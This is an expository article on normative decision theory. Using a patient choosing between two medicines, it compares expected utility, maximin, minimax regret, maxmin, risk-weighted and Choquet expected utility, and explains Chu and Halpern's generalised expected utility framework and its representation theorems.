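# General frameworks for decision theories and the choice of a decision procedure

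## What a decision theory is and how its rivals differ

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose when they do not know what each option will lead to. Its descriptive branch aims to explain how people actually choose, while its normative branch, the concern here, aims to identify how a rational agent would choose. The most widely used normative answer is to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible result of an act by its probability, adding these up, and choosing the act with the highest total. It has many rivals, some designed for agents who dislike risk and others for agents whose evidence is too limited to support exact probabilities. Researchers have built formal frameworks in which expected utility and most of these rivals are special cases of one model. Within such a model, an agent's choice among the rival theories is also a decision problem,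 which one can study with the same tools.

### The parts of a decision problem

The usual set-up comes from the statistician Leonard Savage (1954). An agent chooses among several *acts*. Exactly one of several possible *states* of the world obtains, and she cannot control which. An act and a state together determine one *outcome*, so an act is formally a function from states to outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, going for a stroll without an umbrella is the function that assigns a very comfortable stroll to the state without rain and a miserable wet stroll to the state with rain.

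The agent attaches a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how much she values it. These numbers must represent more than the order of her preferences, and her preferences between lotteries supply the extra information. Suppose she prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, Bangkok gets 0.75. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would have got 4. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, but comparisons of the differences between utilities are meaningful, since Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either scale.

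She also has beliefs about the states. In the standard case, she has a *credence* in each state, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and her credences sum to 1. A *decision problem* consists of the acts, the states, the outcomes, and the agent's utilities and beliefs.

*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) gives the example of a patient who has one of two illnesses, but the doctor cannot tell which. Medicine 1 almost completely cures illness 1 and does nothing for illness 2. Medicine 2 worsens illness 1 and completely cures illness 2. The patient's present condition has utility 3. After listening to the doctor, the patient has credence 0.4 in illness 1 and 0.6 in illness 2.

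| | Illness 1 (credence 0.4) | Illness 2 (credence 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 |

### Rule, theory and procedure

A *decision rule* is a function that takes a decision problem and returns an evaluation of the acts. In *Great Expectations. Part II*, Chu and Halpern take this evaluation to be a ranking, while Pettigrew takes it to be the set of acts that the agent may choose. Given a complete ranking of a few acts, we can get such a set by taking the top-ranked ones, but we can't recover the ranking from the set because it leaves the order of the rejected acts open.

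A *decision theory* is the claim that a particular rule is the rational one, though usage varies, and Pettigrew applies the term to the function itself. Separating the rule from the claim is useful because one can compute what maximin recommends, or prove a theorem about it, without believing that anyone ought to follow it.

A *decision procedure* is what an agent actually does to reach a choice. The agent need not believe it is correct or be able to write it down. A general reference entry, also titled *Decision Theory*, says explicitly that expected utility theory offers maximisation as a standard for assessing the results of procedures, not as a procedure itself. A patient who does whatever her doctor recommends, and so ends up with medicine 2, meets the standard without calculating anything. Another patient may be convinced of expected utility theory, attempt the calculation in his head,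 get it wrong and take medicine 1. Pettigrew grants that a correct theory might be too demanding for some agents to use, but he sets the difficulty aside by assuming that an agent who adopts a rule always picks an act that the rule permits. Results that rest on this assumption concern ideal agents, and they apply to people only to the extent that people can carry out the rule.

### Four rules and one patient

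*Expected utility* multiplies the utility of an act in each state by the credence in that state and adds the products:

EU(a) = P(s₁)·u(a, s₁) + … + P(sₙ)·u(a, sₙ)

Here P(s) is the credence in state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of act a in that state. Medicine 1 gets 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 and medicine 2 gets 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so medicine 2 ranks higher. If p is the credence in illness 1, the two expected utilities are 3 + 6p and 10 − 10p, which are equal at p = 0.4375. A patient with a credence of 0.44 in illness 1, only four percentage points higher, should therefore take medicine 1.

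*Maximin* ranks acts by their worst outcomes. It goes back to the mathematician Abraham Wald and belongs to a family of rules for agents who cannot assign even subjective probabilities to the states. The worst outcome of medicine 1 has a utility of 3 and the worst outcome of medicine 2 has a utility of 0, so maximin ranks medicine 1 higher. The ranking depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on credences or the distances between utilities. Medicine 1 would still rank higher if the value of a complete cure rose from 10 to 10,000.

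*Minimax regret* also uses no credences, but it does use distances between utilities. An act's regret in a given state is the difference between its utility and that of the best act available in that state, and the rule favours the act whose largest regret is smallest. Under illness 1 the best act is worth 9, so medicine 1 has regret 0 and medicine 2 has regret 9. Under illness 2 the best act is worth 10, so medicine 1 has regret 7 and medicine 2 has regret 0. The largest regret is 7 for medicine 1 and 9 for medicine 2, so the rule again favours medicine 1.

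Because regret compares an act with the alternatives, adding an option can change how the existing ones rank. If we add a third medicine worth −10 under illness 1 and 13 under illness 2, the largest regrets become 10, 9 and 19. Medicine 2 now ranks above medicine 1, and the new medicine ranks last. Defenders of expected utility consider this kind of reversal a fault unless the added option carries information about the states. People are still prone to it. *Decision Theory* cites work by Redelmeier and Shafir in which physicians were less likely to prescribe ibuprofen when they could also prescribe piroxicam, an inferior drug.

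The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed *maxmin expected utility*, also called Γ-maximin, in 1989. It is for an agent whose beliefs are imprecise. She has a *credal set*, a set of probability functions that her evidence leaves open, instead of a single probability function. Each act has an expected utility under each function in the set, and the rule selects the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the probability of illness 1 can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, the lowest expected utility is 4.2 for medicine 1 (at 0.2) and 4 for medicine 2 (at 0.6), so the rule selects medicine 1.

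| Rule | What it needs to know about belief | Medicine 1 | Medicine 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | one credence per state | 5.4 | 6 | Medicine 2 |
| Maximin | nothing | 3 | 0 | Medicine 1 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | nothing | 7 | 9 | Medicine 1 |
| Maxmin expected utility | a credal set, here 0.2 to 0.6 for illness 1 | 4.2 | 4 | Medicine 1 |

The fact that three rules agree against one is no evidence about which is right, since a different table of utilities would divide them differently. Chu and Halpern describe maxmin expected utility as in a sense a hybrid of expected utility and maximin, and the example fits that description. If the credal set contains only the value 0.4, the rule becomes expected utility, and if the set runs from 0 to 1, the lowest expected utilities are 3 and 0, the same figures as for maximin. Between these extremes, the choice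 depends on how wide the set is. With a range of 0.3 to 0.5, which has the same midpoint as before, the rule favors medicine 2, whose lowest expected utility is 5, compared with 4.8 for medicine 1.

### What the rivals change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining them, and sorts rival theories by which part they replace. Some rivals change the utility function to allow for outcomes that are infinitely good or that an agent cannot compare. Most of the disputes that follow are about how to represent beliefs, how to combine beliefs with utilities, and how an act and the state of the world depend on each other.

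The classic reason for changing the representation of belief is a case that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of credences fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second, once we subtract the probability of yellow from both sides, requires black to be more probable than red. Maxmin expected utility yields both preferences if the credal set lets the probability of black run from 0 to 2/3. If winning $100 has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, the lowest expected utilities are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for black or yellow, and 1/3 for red or yellow.

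A credal set gives each act a range of expected utilities, so the agent still has to choose a rule for comparing acts. For the patient whose probability of illness 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the range is 4.2 to 6.6 for medicine 1 and 4 to 8 for medicine 2. Maxmin expected utility compares the lowest value in each range, which favours medicine 1. Pettigrew also considers a rule that computes expected utility at the midpoint of the set, here 0.4, which favours medicine 2. A more permissive rule, maximality, excludes an act only if some alternative has higher expected utility on every probability function in the set. Neither medicine does better on all of them, so the patient may take either. Changing how we represent belief therefore also changes how belief and utility combine.

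Other rivals keep the credences exact and change only how they are combined with utilities. They are usually motivated by a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, expected utility theory allows the first preference only if 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second only if the reverse is true. Imprecise belief cannot explain these preferences, because all the probabilities are known.

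The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility permits the Allais preferences. It starts from an act's worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. With R(p) = p², which makes an agent averse to risk, medicine 1 is worth 3 + 0.4² × 6 = 3.96 and medicine 2 is worth 0 + 0.6² × 10 = 3.6. The patient should now take medicine 1, even though their credences and utilities are the same as before. The Hurwicz criterion, for agents with no probabilities, takes a weighted average of an act's best and worst outcomes, where the weight λ on the best expresses optimism. Medicine 1 is then worth 3 + 6λ and medicine 2 is worth 10λ, so only a patient with λ above 0.75 would choose medicine 2.

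The discussion so far has assumed act-state independence, which means that the agent's choice of act has no bearing on which state obtains. This assumption is safe for the patient, because taking a pill does not change the diagnosis. It fails in an example from *Decision Theory*, in which a man decides whether to drink at a party before driving home. He assigns −100 to drinking and having an accident, 1 to drinking and getting home safely, −101 to staying sober and having an accident, and 0 to staying sober and getting home safely. If he uses the same probability of an accident for both acts, the expected utility of drinking is higher by exactly 1, whatever that probability is. The resulting advice to drink is absurd because drinking makes an accident more likely. If the probability of an accident is 0.1 when he drinks and 0.01 when he stays sober, drinking has an expected utility of −9.1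 and staying sober has one of −1.01.

The repair is to use the probability of each state *if* the agent performs the act, but decision theorists disagree about how to read that "if". Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, which reflects any evidence the act provides about the state. Causal decision theory counts only the act's influence on the state. One event can be evidence of another without causing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates with a coin of unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next but does not cause it. The two theories agree about the driver but disagree in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where an agent's choice is evidence of a prediction that someone has already made. Both maximise expected utility, but according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*,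 they differ in which states an agent may use to set up the problem. The states must be probabilistically independent of her acts for evidential theory and causally independent of them for causal theory.

### Comparing the rules and choosing among them

These rules take different inputs, but they can still give the same verdict. Given the values in the table, a patient who uses maximin and a patient who maximises expected utility with credence 0.5 in illness 1 both take medicine 1. If the value of medicine 2 under illness 2 were 20 instead of 10, the expected utility maximiser would switch to medicine 2, which would have an expected utility of 10, compared with 6 for medicine 1. The maximin patient would still take medicine 1, because the worst outcomes would be unchanged. Reproducing a single ranking is therefore not enough for a general model to contain maximin. The model has to match maximin's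 ranking in every problem to which maximin applies, and Chu and Halpern hold their own framework to that standard.

Pettigrew argues that an agent cannot choose among decision theories by their results without already using one. A decision theory is an account of which means to take to one's ends, so the natural test of a theory is how well it serves those ends. But working out which means serves them best under uncertainty requires a decision theory.

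Using a decision theory to judge itself can be circular, as the choice between medicines shows. Suppose the patient knows that this is the only decision ahead and must adopt either expected utility or maximin to make it. Adopting expected utility leads to medicine 2, which yields 0 or 10, and adopting maximin leads to medicine 1, which yields 9 or 3. Choosing between the rules is therefore the same as choosing between the medicines. Each rule ranks itself first, expected utility by 6 to 5.4 and maximin by 3 to 0, so the comparison doesn't help the patient choose between them. When the agent does not know which problems she will face, however, a rule can rank a rival above itself. According to Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, theories that accommodate risk do this under some kinds of uncertainty about future decisions, while expected utility in Savage's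 form never does.

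## Generalised expected utility: one formula for many decision rules

An expected utility calculation weights each utility by how likely it is, adds up the results, and compares the totals. Chu and Halpern keep these steps but don't require beliefs to be probabilities or utilities to be numbers, and the operations that replace multiplication, addition and comparison only have to satisfy a few light conditions. They call the result *generalised expected utility*, or GEU. With suitable operations, it can become any of the four rules that the patient with two possible illnesses could use to pick a medicine.

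### Beliefs, utilities and values

In place of a probability function, the framework has a *plausibility measure*. It assigns each event, meaning each set of states, a value in some set P. This set has a lowest value ⊥, a highest value ⊤ and an order on the values, and the measure Pl satisfies three conditions:

- Pl(∅) = ⊥, so the event that contains no states has the lowest value.
- Pl(S) = ⊤, so the event that contains every state has the highest value.
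- If every state in X is also in Y, then Pl(X) is no higher than Pl(Y).

Probability meets these conditions, with values from 0 to 1. It also obeys an addition law, so the probabilities of individual states determine the probability of any event made up of them. Plausibility measures need not obey such a law, so two agents can agree on the plausibility of every state and still disagree about larger events.

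The order on P can be partial, which lets the framework handle credal sets. Suppose the patient's probability of illness 1, written p, could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The plausibility of illness 1 is then the function that maps each admissible p to itself, and the plausibility of illness 2 is the function that maps p to 1 − p. One function is at least as high as another in the order if its value is at least as high at every admissible p. Illness 2 is more probable at p = 0.2 and illness 1 is more probable at p = 0.6, so neither illness is more plausible than the other. The translation loses no information, because we can recover the original credal set from these functions.

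Utilities come from a set U with a relation "at most as good as". The relation only has to be reflexive, meaning that each utility is at most as good as itself. An agent may therefore be unable to compare some outcomes, or may even have circular preferences.

An *expectation domain* combines the two. It consists of U, P, a further set V of values with its own reflexive relation, and two operations. The operation ⊗ takes a plausibility and a utility and returns a value, as multiplication does in the ordinary case. The operation ⊕ takes two values and returns a value, as addition does. Chu and Halpern impose four conditions:

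- **E1.** Adding x ⊕ y to z gives the same value as adding x to y ⊕ z.
- **E2.** Swapping the two values in x ⊕ y leaves the result unchanged.
- **E3.** Multiplying a utility x by the highest plausibility returns x itself, so ⊤ ⊗ x = x.
- **E4.** U is part of V, and V orders the members of U exactly as U does.

E1 and E2 together ensure that the total does not depend on the order in which we combine the terms. By E3, the value of a utility that the agent is sure to get is that utility itself. E4 requires the ordering of values to preserve the agent's preferences among utilities. These conditions leave out much of ordinary arithmetic. Multiplication need not distribute over addition, subtraction need not be possible, and raising one of an act's utilities need not raise the act's value.

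The GEU of an act a is

GEU(a) = [Pl(a yields x₁) ⊗ x₁] ⊕ … ⊕ [Pl(a yields xₖ) ⊗ xₖ]

where x₁ to xₖ are the different utilities that a can yield, and "a yields x" is the event containing all the states in which its outcome has utility x. Every act has finitely many possible outcomes, by assumption, so the sum is finite. The rule ranks acts by these values, using the order on V.

The formula has one term for each utility, not one for each state. In ordinary expected utility, both methods give the same total, because we can add the probabilities of two states before or after multiplying by a utility they share. With arbitrary operations, the totals may differ. Grouping states by utility guarantees that a medicine worth 5 under either illness has the value ⊤ ⊗ 5 = 5 in every expectation domain. For each utility, the calculation then needs only the plausibility that the act yields it.

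### Representing a ranking and representing a rule

A *preference relation* is one ranking of one set of acts. Chu and Halpern proved in earlier work, restated as Theorem 3.1, that every preference relation has a GEU representation. For any ranking, some choice of utilities, plausibilities and operations gives GEU values that produce it. We can make this choice after seeing the ranking. If a patient prefers medicine 1, we can credit her with whatever beliefs and tastes make medicine 1 rank first.

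A decision rule is harder to represent than a single ranking because it returns a ranking for every decision problem in its domain, and each problem already includes the utilities and beliefs. To represent rule R₂ by rule R₁, we need a translation that turns each input of R₂ into an input of R₁ for which R₁ gives the same ranking as R₂ gives for the original. The translation must keep the acts, states, outcomes and utilities, as well as the beliefs if both problems include them. It may change the set of values V, its order, and the operations ⊕ and ⊗. We can then describe a user of R₂ as a user of R₁ without attributing to her beliefs or desires she does not have.

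Expected utility fails to represent maximin by this standard. Suppose there are two illnesses and four treatments, which cover every combination of utility 0 or 1 under each illness. The treatment that works only for illness 1 has a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks it level with the treatment that never works. Its expected utility is the probability of illness 1, so expected utility reproduces the tie only if that probability is 0. By the same argument, the probability of illness 2 must also be 0. But the two probabilities must sum to 1, so no probabilities reproduce maximin's ranking, even though maximin's input contains no beliefs and we are free to add any we like.

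The same argument explains the limits of an earlier attempt at unification. In 2001 Daniel Lehmann proposed a "unified general theory of decision" meant to cover both numerical and qualitative decision theories. His rule maximises expected utility, but it allows utilities to be *nonstandard* real numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, and compares the totals using a special order. If one outcome is infinitely worse than the others, any ordinary chance of it outweighs every possible gain elsewhere, which is roughly how maximin treats a worst case. According to Chu and Halpern, Lehmann argued informally that his theory includes maximin. They regard his rule as a special case of GEU and as clearly not universal in their sense. On ordinary real numbers his order is the usual one and his rule is expected utility, so it also fails on the four-treatments example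 unless we replace the patient's utilities. It also averages utilities by probability, so it cannot represent an agent whose beliefs are a credal set.

Chu and Halpern compare a representation to a reduction in the theory of computation, where one shows that a method for solving one problem can solve another. One could arrange decision rules in a hierarchy, as computer scientists arrange problems by which reduces to which, but Chu and Halpern do not pursue this.

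### Four rules from the same formula

Expected utility is the simplest case. P is the interval from 0 to 1, utilities and values are real numbers, and ⊗ and ⊕ are ordinary multiplication and addition. With a credence of 0.4 in illness 1, the formula gives 5.4 for medicine 1 and 6 for medicine 2, as before.

For maximin, let every nonempty event have plausibility 1 and the empty event have plausibility 0. Let ⊕ take the smaller of two values. Set 1 ⊗ x = x and 0 ⊗ x = ∞. Infinity works here as zero does in ordinary addition, since the smaller of x and ∞ is always x. Medicine 1 then has the value min(9, 3) = 3 and medicine 2 has the value min(0, 10) = 0. Because every nonempty event has the same plausibility, an act's value depends only on its worst utility.

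Minimax regret takes more work because the regret of an act depends on which other acts are available, and the formula has no term for the alternatives. Chu and Halpern put this information into the plausibility measure. Let M(X) be the highest utility that any available act yields in any state in X. They define

Pl(X) = e^(M(X) − M(S))

for each nonempty event, with Pl(∅) = 0. The multiplication is x ⊗ y = y − log x for x above 0, and ∞ for x = 0, and ⊕ again takes the smaller value. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so each term in the formula is a utility plus the amount by which M(X) falls short of M(S).

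In the medicine example, the best available utility is 9 under illness 1 and 10 under illness 2, so M(S) = 10. Illness 1 has plausibility e⁻¹, about 0.37, and illness 2 has plausibility 1. For medicine 1, the terms are 9 − log(e⁻¹) = 10 and 3 − log 1 = 3, and the GEU value is the smaller, 3. For medicine 2, they are 0 + 1 = 1 and 10 + 0 = 10, so the value is 1. The maximum regrets were 7 and 9, so these values equal 10 − 7 and 10 − 9. In general, an act's GEU value is M(S) minus its maximum regret, so ranking acts by highest value is the same as ranking them by lowest maximum regret. The construction requires M(S) to be finite. If the best available utility has no upper limit across the states, every act has infinite regret and the rule ranks them all equally.

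These plausibilities do not measure how likely the patient thinks either illness is. Adding the third medicine, worth −10 under illness 1 and 13 under illness 2, raises M(S) to 13. This cuts the plausibility of illness 1 from e⁻¹ to e⁻⁴, about 0.02, though the patient has learned nothing about her condition. The values of the three medicines become 3, 4 and −6, which are 13 minus their regrets of 10, 9 and 19, so the formula reproduces the reversal between the first two medicines. The translation is legitimate because minimax regret takes no beliefs as input, so there are none to preserve.

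For maxmin expected utility, the values in V are functions that assign a number to each probability function in the credal set. Both operations work separately at each probability function, so the value of medicine 1 is the function 3 + 6p and the value of medicine 2 is 10 − 10p, with p between 0.2 and 0.6. We rank these functions by their lowest values, which are 4.2 for medicine 1 and 4 for medicine 2, so medicine 1 ranks higher. The lowest value of a constant function is the constant itself, so this order agrees with the usual order on utilities, as E4 requires.

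| Rule | Plausibility of an event | ⊗ | ⊕ | Medicine 1 | Medicine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | its probability | multiply | add | 5.4 | 6 |
| Maximin | 1, or 0 if the event is empty | keep the utility, or ∞ if plausibility is 0 | take the smaller | 3 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | e^(M(X) − M(S)), or 0 if the event is empty | subtract the log of the plausibility, or ∞ if plausibility is 0 | take the smaller | 3 | 1 |
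| Maxmin expected utility | its probability at each point of the credal set | multiply at each point | add at each point | 3 + 6p, lowest value 4.2 | 10 − 10p, lowest value 4 |

In maximin and minimax regret, the caution comes from ⊕, which keeps only the smallest term. In maxmin expected utility, ⊕ is plain addition, and the caution comes from the order on V, so we can get other rules for imprecise beliefs by changing the order alone. Comparing the two functions at the midpoint of the credal set gives the midpoint rule, and ranking one function above another only when it is higher at every p gives maximality. Chu and Halpern present their results partly as a technique for designing rules this way.

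### Which rules have a GEU representation

Theorem 3.5 answers the question exactly: a decision rule has a GEU representation if and only if it respects utility and is uniform.

A rule *respects utility* if it ranks acts of constant utility by that utility. If one treatment is worth 5 under both illnesses and another is worth 6 under both, the rule must rank the second higher. GEU always respects utility, by E3 and E4, and so do most familiar rules. An exception is a satisficing rule with a threshold of 5, which treats all utilities of 5 or more as equally good. It would rank the two treatments equally, so it has no GEU representation. We could get the same verdicts from GEU by first giving both treatments the same utility, but that would misdescribe the patient's tastes.

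A rule is *uniform* if replacing an act with an indistinguishable one never changes how the rule compares it with the others. When a problem includes no beliefs, two acts are indistinguishable if they have the same utility in every state. When it includes beliefs, they are indistinguishable if each utility is equally plausible under both acts. For instance, with credence 0.5 in each of two illnesses, a treatment worth 9 under illness 1 and 3 under illness 2 is indistinguishable from one worth 3 under illness 1 and 9 under illness 2.

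Both conditions are necessary because the GEU formula uses only an act's possible utilities and the plausibility of each, so indistinguishable acts have the same value whatever operations we choose.

To show that the conditions are also sufficient, Chu and Halpern construct an expectation domain in which the value of an act is its full description. They define p ⊗ u as the set {(p, u)} and ⊕ as the union of two sets. With a credence of 0.4 in illness 1, medicine 1 has the value {(0.4, 9), (0.6, 3)} and medicine 2 has the value {(0.4, 0), (0.6, 10)}. They then rank these sets in the same order as the rule ranks the corresponding acts. This ranking is consistent because uniformity requires two acts with the same description to have the same place in the rule's ranking. Respect for utility ensures that it does not conflict with E4. For rules that do not use beliefs, each event serves as its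 own plausibility, and the value of an act becomes a complete list of states and utilities.

The proof places no limit on how complicated the order on V may be, so the framework may not rule out enough to be informative. For the four special cases above, however, we can write down the operations and the order in a line or two without already knowing the ranking.

Uniformity excludes some rules even when beliefs are ordinary probabilities. Suppose the patient has credence 0.5 in each illness and three treatments to choose from. Treatment A is worth 0 under illness 1 and 1 under illness 2, treatment B is worth 1 and 0, and treatment C is worth 0 and 2. A and B each give an even chance of 0 or 1, so they are indistinguishable. But minimax regret ranks A above B, because A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 2, from illness 2, where B yields 0 and C yields 2. If we defined minimax regret as a rule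 that takes credences as input but ignores them, it would not be uniform and would have no GEU representation. It has one only because, as usually defined, it takes no beliefs as input, so we can supply a plausibility measure that encodes the best available utilities.

### Lotteries and rules that allow for risk

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility satisfies both conditions. It depends on the probability of getting at least each level of utility, which we can calculate by adding up probabilities in the act's description.

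Economists usually state rules of this kind for lotteries, which list outcomes with their probabilities and involve no states. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced that setting in the 1940s. Chu and Halpern show that acts can represent lotteries. They take the states to be the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, with a uniform probability, and turn each lottery into an act by dividing the interval. Allais's gamble with three possible prizes becomes an act that pays $5 million below 0.10, $1 million from 0.10 up to 0.99, and nothing from 0.99 up.

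This method depends on probabilities adding up, so lotteries with more general plausibilities need a different set of states. Each of these states specifies how every lottery would turn out if the agent chose it. The act corresponding to a lottery returns the outcome the state specifies for that lottery, and a single plausibility measure over the states reproduces the plausibilities of all the lotteries.

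Rankings of acts can express more preferences than rankings of lotteries. An agent might prefer winning a prize if a fair coin lands heads to winning the same prize if it lands tails. The two options are different acts but the same lottery, so no ranking of lotteries can express her preference. Every ranking of lotteries, however, corresponds to some ranking of acts. GEU can represent every uniform rule for lotteries that respects utility. Chu and Halpern's examples include rank-dependent expected utility, cumulative prospect theory, Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, and a rule by Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy whose lotteries use degrees of possibility instead of probabilities.

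Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined the two settings in 1963. In their model the outcome of an act is a lottery, as when a bet on a horse race pays out a roulette ticket. The roulette wheel has objective probabilities, while any probabilities the agent assigns to the horses are subjective. GEU applies its formula twice, possibly with different operations each time. It first assigns values to the roulette lotteries, then uses those values as the utilities in the calculation for the horses.

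### Choquet expected utility

The best-known rule that GEU cannot represent is Schmeidler's (1989), which uses a form of integration that Gustave Choquet developed in the 1950s. The rule represents beliefs by a *capacity* ν, a plausibility measure whose values are numbers from 0 to 1. The capacity of an event need not equal the sum of the capacities of its parts. In Ellsberg's urn, an agent who knows only the combined number of black and yellow balls might set ν(black) = 0 and ν(yellow) = 0, but ν(black or yellow) = 2/3.

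To calculate the *Choquet expected utility* of an act, we arrange its possible utilities from lowest to highest, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, and compute

CEU(a) = x₁ + ν(at least x₂) · (x₂ − x₁) + … + ν(at least xₙ) · (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

where "at least x" is the event that the act yields a utility of x or more. The agent is sure of x₁. Each further step up counts in proportion to her belief that she will get at least that far. When ν is a probability function, the total is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's formula has the same shape, with R applied to a probability in place of ν.

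Suppose the patient sets ν(illness 1) = 0.2 and ν(illness 2) = 0.4, the lowest probabilities that the credal set from 0.2 to 0.6 allows. Then medicine 1 is worth 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.2 and medicine 2 is worth 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, the same values as under maxmin expected utility. The values match because ν is a *belief function*, a kind of capacity that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed to measure how strongly the evidence supports an event. For every belief function there is a set of probability functions whose lowest probability for each event equals the degree of belief in it. Schmeidler's 1986 results imply that the Choquet value of an act is then its lowest expected utility over that set.

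Even so, Choquet expected utility is not uniform. Chu and Halpern demonstrate this with two acts and three states:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act a₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Act a₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The agent's degree of belief in an event is 1 if the event includes both s₁ and s₂, and 0 otherwise. She is certain that one of these two states obtains but has no evidence about which. Under either act, each utility comes from a single state, and her belief in each single state is 0. Both acts therefore have the same description, with utilities 1, 2 and 3 each having plausibility 0. This makes the acts indistinguishable, so every GEU representation that keeps her beliefs must give them the same value.

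Their Choquet values differ. For a₁, getting at least 2 requires s₂ or s₃, and getting 3 requires s₃. Both events have belief 0, so the value of a₁ is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. For a₂, getting at least 2 requires s₁ or s₂, which has belief 1, and getting 3 requires s₁, which has belief 0. The value of a₂ is therefore 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

The Choquet rule's preference for a₂ is hard to fault. The agent is certain that s₃ does not obtain, and in the two remaining states a₂ yields 3 and 2 while a₁ yields 1 and 2. Since a₂ is never worse in those states and might be better, there is reason to choose it whether or not one accepts the Choquet rule. The example therefore counts against uniformity as a requirement of rationality, at least for non-additive beliefs. Chu and Halpern concede much of this. They defend the condition for rules without beliefs, because if an agent distinguishes between two acts with the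 same utility in every state, her utility function has probably left out something she cares about. They find it less compelling for rules with beliefs, because the likelihood of getting one of several utilities may matter even when the likelihoods of the individual utilities do not determine it.

This seems to conflict with the earlier results, because maxmin expected utility has a GEU representation and agrees with Choquet expected utility whenever the capacity is a belief function. In the example, the corresponding credal set contains every probability function that assigns s₃ probability 0. If q is the probability of s₁, the expected utilities are 2 − q for a₁ and 2 + q for a₂, with minimums of 1 and 2. GEU can reproduce these numbers from the credal set.

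However, the two inputs describe the agent's beliefs differently. In the belief function, s₁ and s₃ both have the value 0, so they are equally plausible. In the credal set, s₃ always has probability 0 while s₁ can have any probability up to 1, so s₁ is strictly more plausible. Replacing the belief function with the credal set therefore changes the agent's stated beliefs, which is not allowed under the definition of representation.

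### Keeping only the order

Chu and Halpern also consider a looser standard, which they call an *ordinal* representation. The translation may change the utilities and plausibilities, as long as it preserves how any two outcomes compare in utility and how any two events compare in plausibility. By Theorem 3.7, a rule has an ordinal GEU representation if and only if it *weakly* respects utility.

The weak condition applies only to constant acts, which lead to the same outcome in every state. It doesn't cover an act that yields tea if it rains and coffee if it doesn't, even for someone who values the two drinks equally. A rule could therefore rank that act below getting tea for certain and still meet the condition. The satisficing rule fails even the weak condition, because it ranks a certain outcome worth 5 and a certain outcome worth 6 equally.

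The proof pairs each utility with a label giving the outcome it came from, and each plausibility with a label giving its event. Comparisons ignore the labels, so the order stays the same. The operations use the labels to build a complete record of the outcome that the act yields in each state. Different acts always have different records, so uniformity no longer matters, and we can copy the rule's ranking onto the records as in Theorem 3.5.

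For the two acts with Choquet values 1 and 2, the plausibility of s₁ becomes (0, {s₁}) and that of s₃ becomes (0, {s₃}). These plausibilities rank equally but are no longer identical. This requires one change to the framework, because different values cannot rank equally in a partial order in the strict sense. The records of a₁ and a₂ now differ, so the order on V can place a₂ higher.

A rule that depends on the distances between utilities, such as expected utility, also has an ordinal representation, because the ranking already reflects those distances and the translation copies the ranking into the order on V. The representation need not keep the distances themselves, so the gain in generality can mean losing information about utilities. Chu and Halpern describe GEU as a universal decision rule, but it covers almost every rule only in this ordinal sense. The stricter claim, which leaves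 utilities and beliefs unchanged, holds only for uniform rules.

### Spreading belief over sets of states

Another way to accommodate Choquet expected utility is to change the formula. *Random fuzzy sets* (Denœux 2026) explains the idea from Dempster and Shafer's theory that makes this possible. A *mass function* m assigns non-negative weights, which sum to 1, to sets of possibilities. The weight on a set represents evidence that the truth lies somewhere in that set and nothing more specific. The degree of belief in an event is the total weight on the sets contained in it.

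We can also work backwards from a capacity to the masses by the *Möbius transform*. The mass of a single state is its capacity. The mass of a pair is the capacity of the pair minus the capacities of its two members:

m({s₁, s₂}) = ν({s₁, s₂}) − ν({s₁}) − ν({s₂})

For larger sets, the formula continues to subtract and add back the capacities of smaller ones. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales*, a 2008 mathematics paper, uses this formula to break any capacity on a finite set into simple parts.

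Each part is a capacity that assigns 1 to every event containing a certain set B and 0 to every other event, and its weight in the total is m(B). For such a capacity the Choquet value of an act is its lowest utility within B, because the agent is certain of getting at least that much and has no belief in getting more. Since the Choquet value of the whole is the weighted sum of the values of the parts,

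CEU(a) = the sum, over all sets B, of m(B) × (the lowest utility of a within B)

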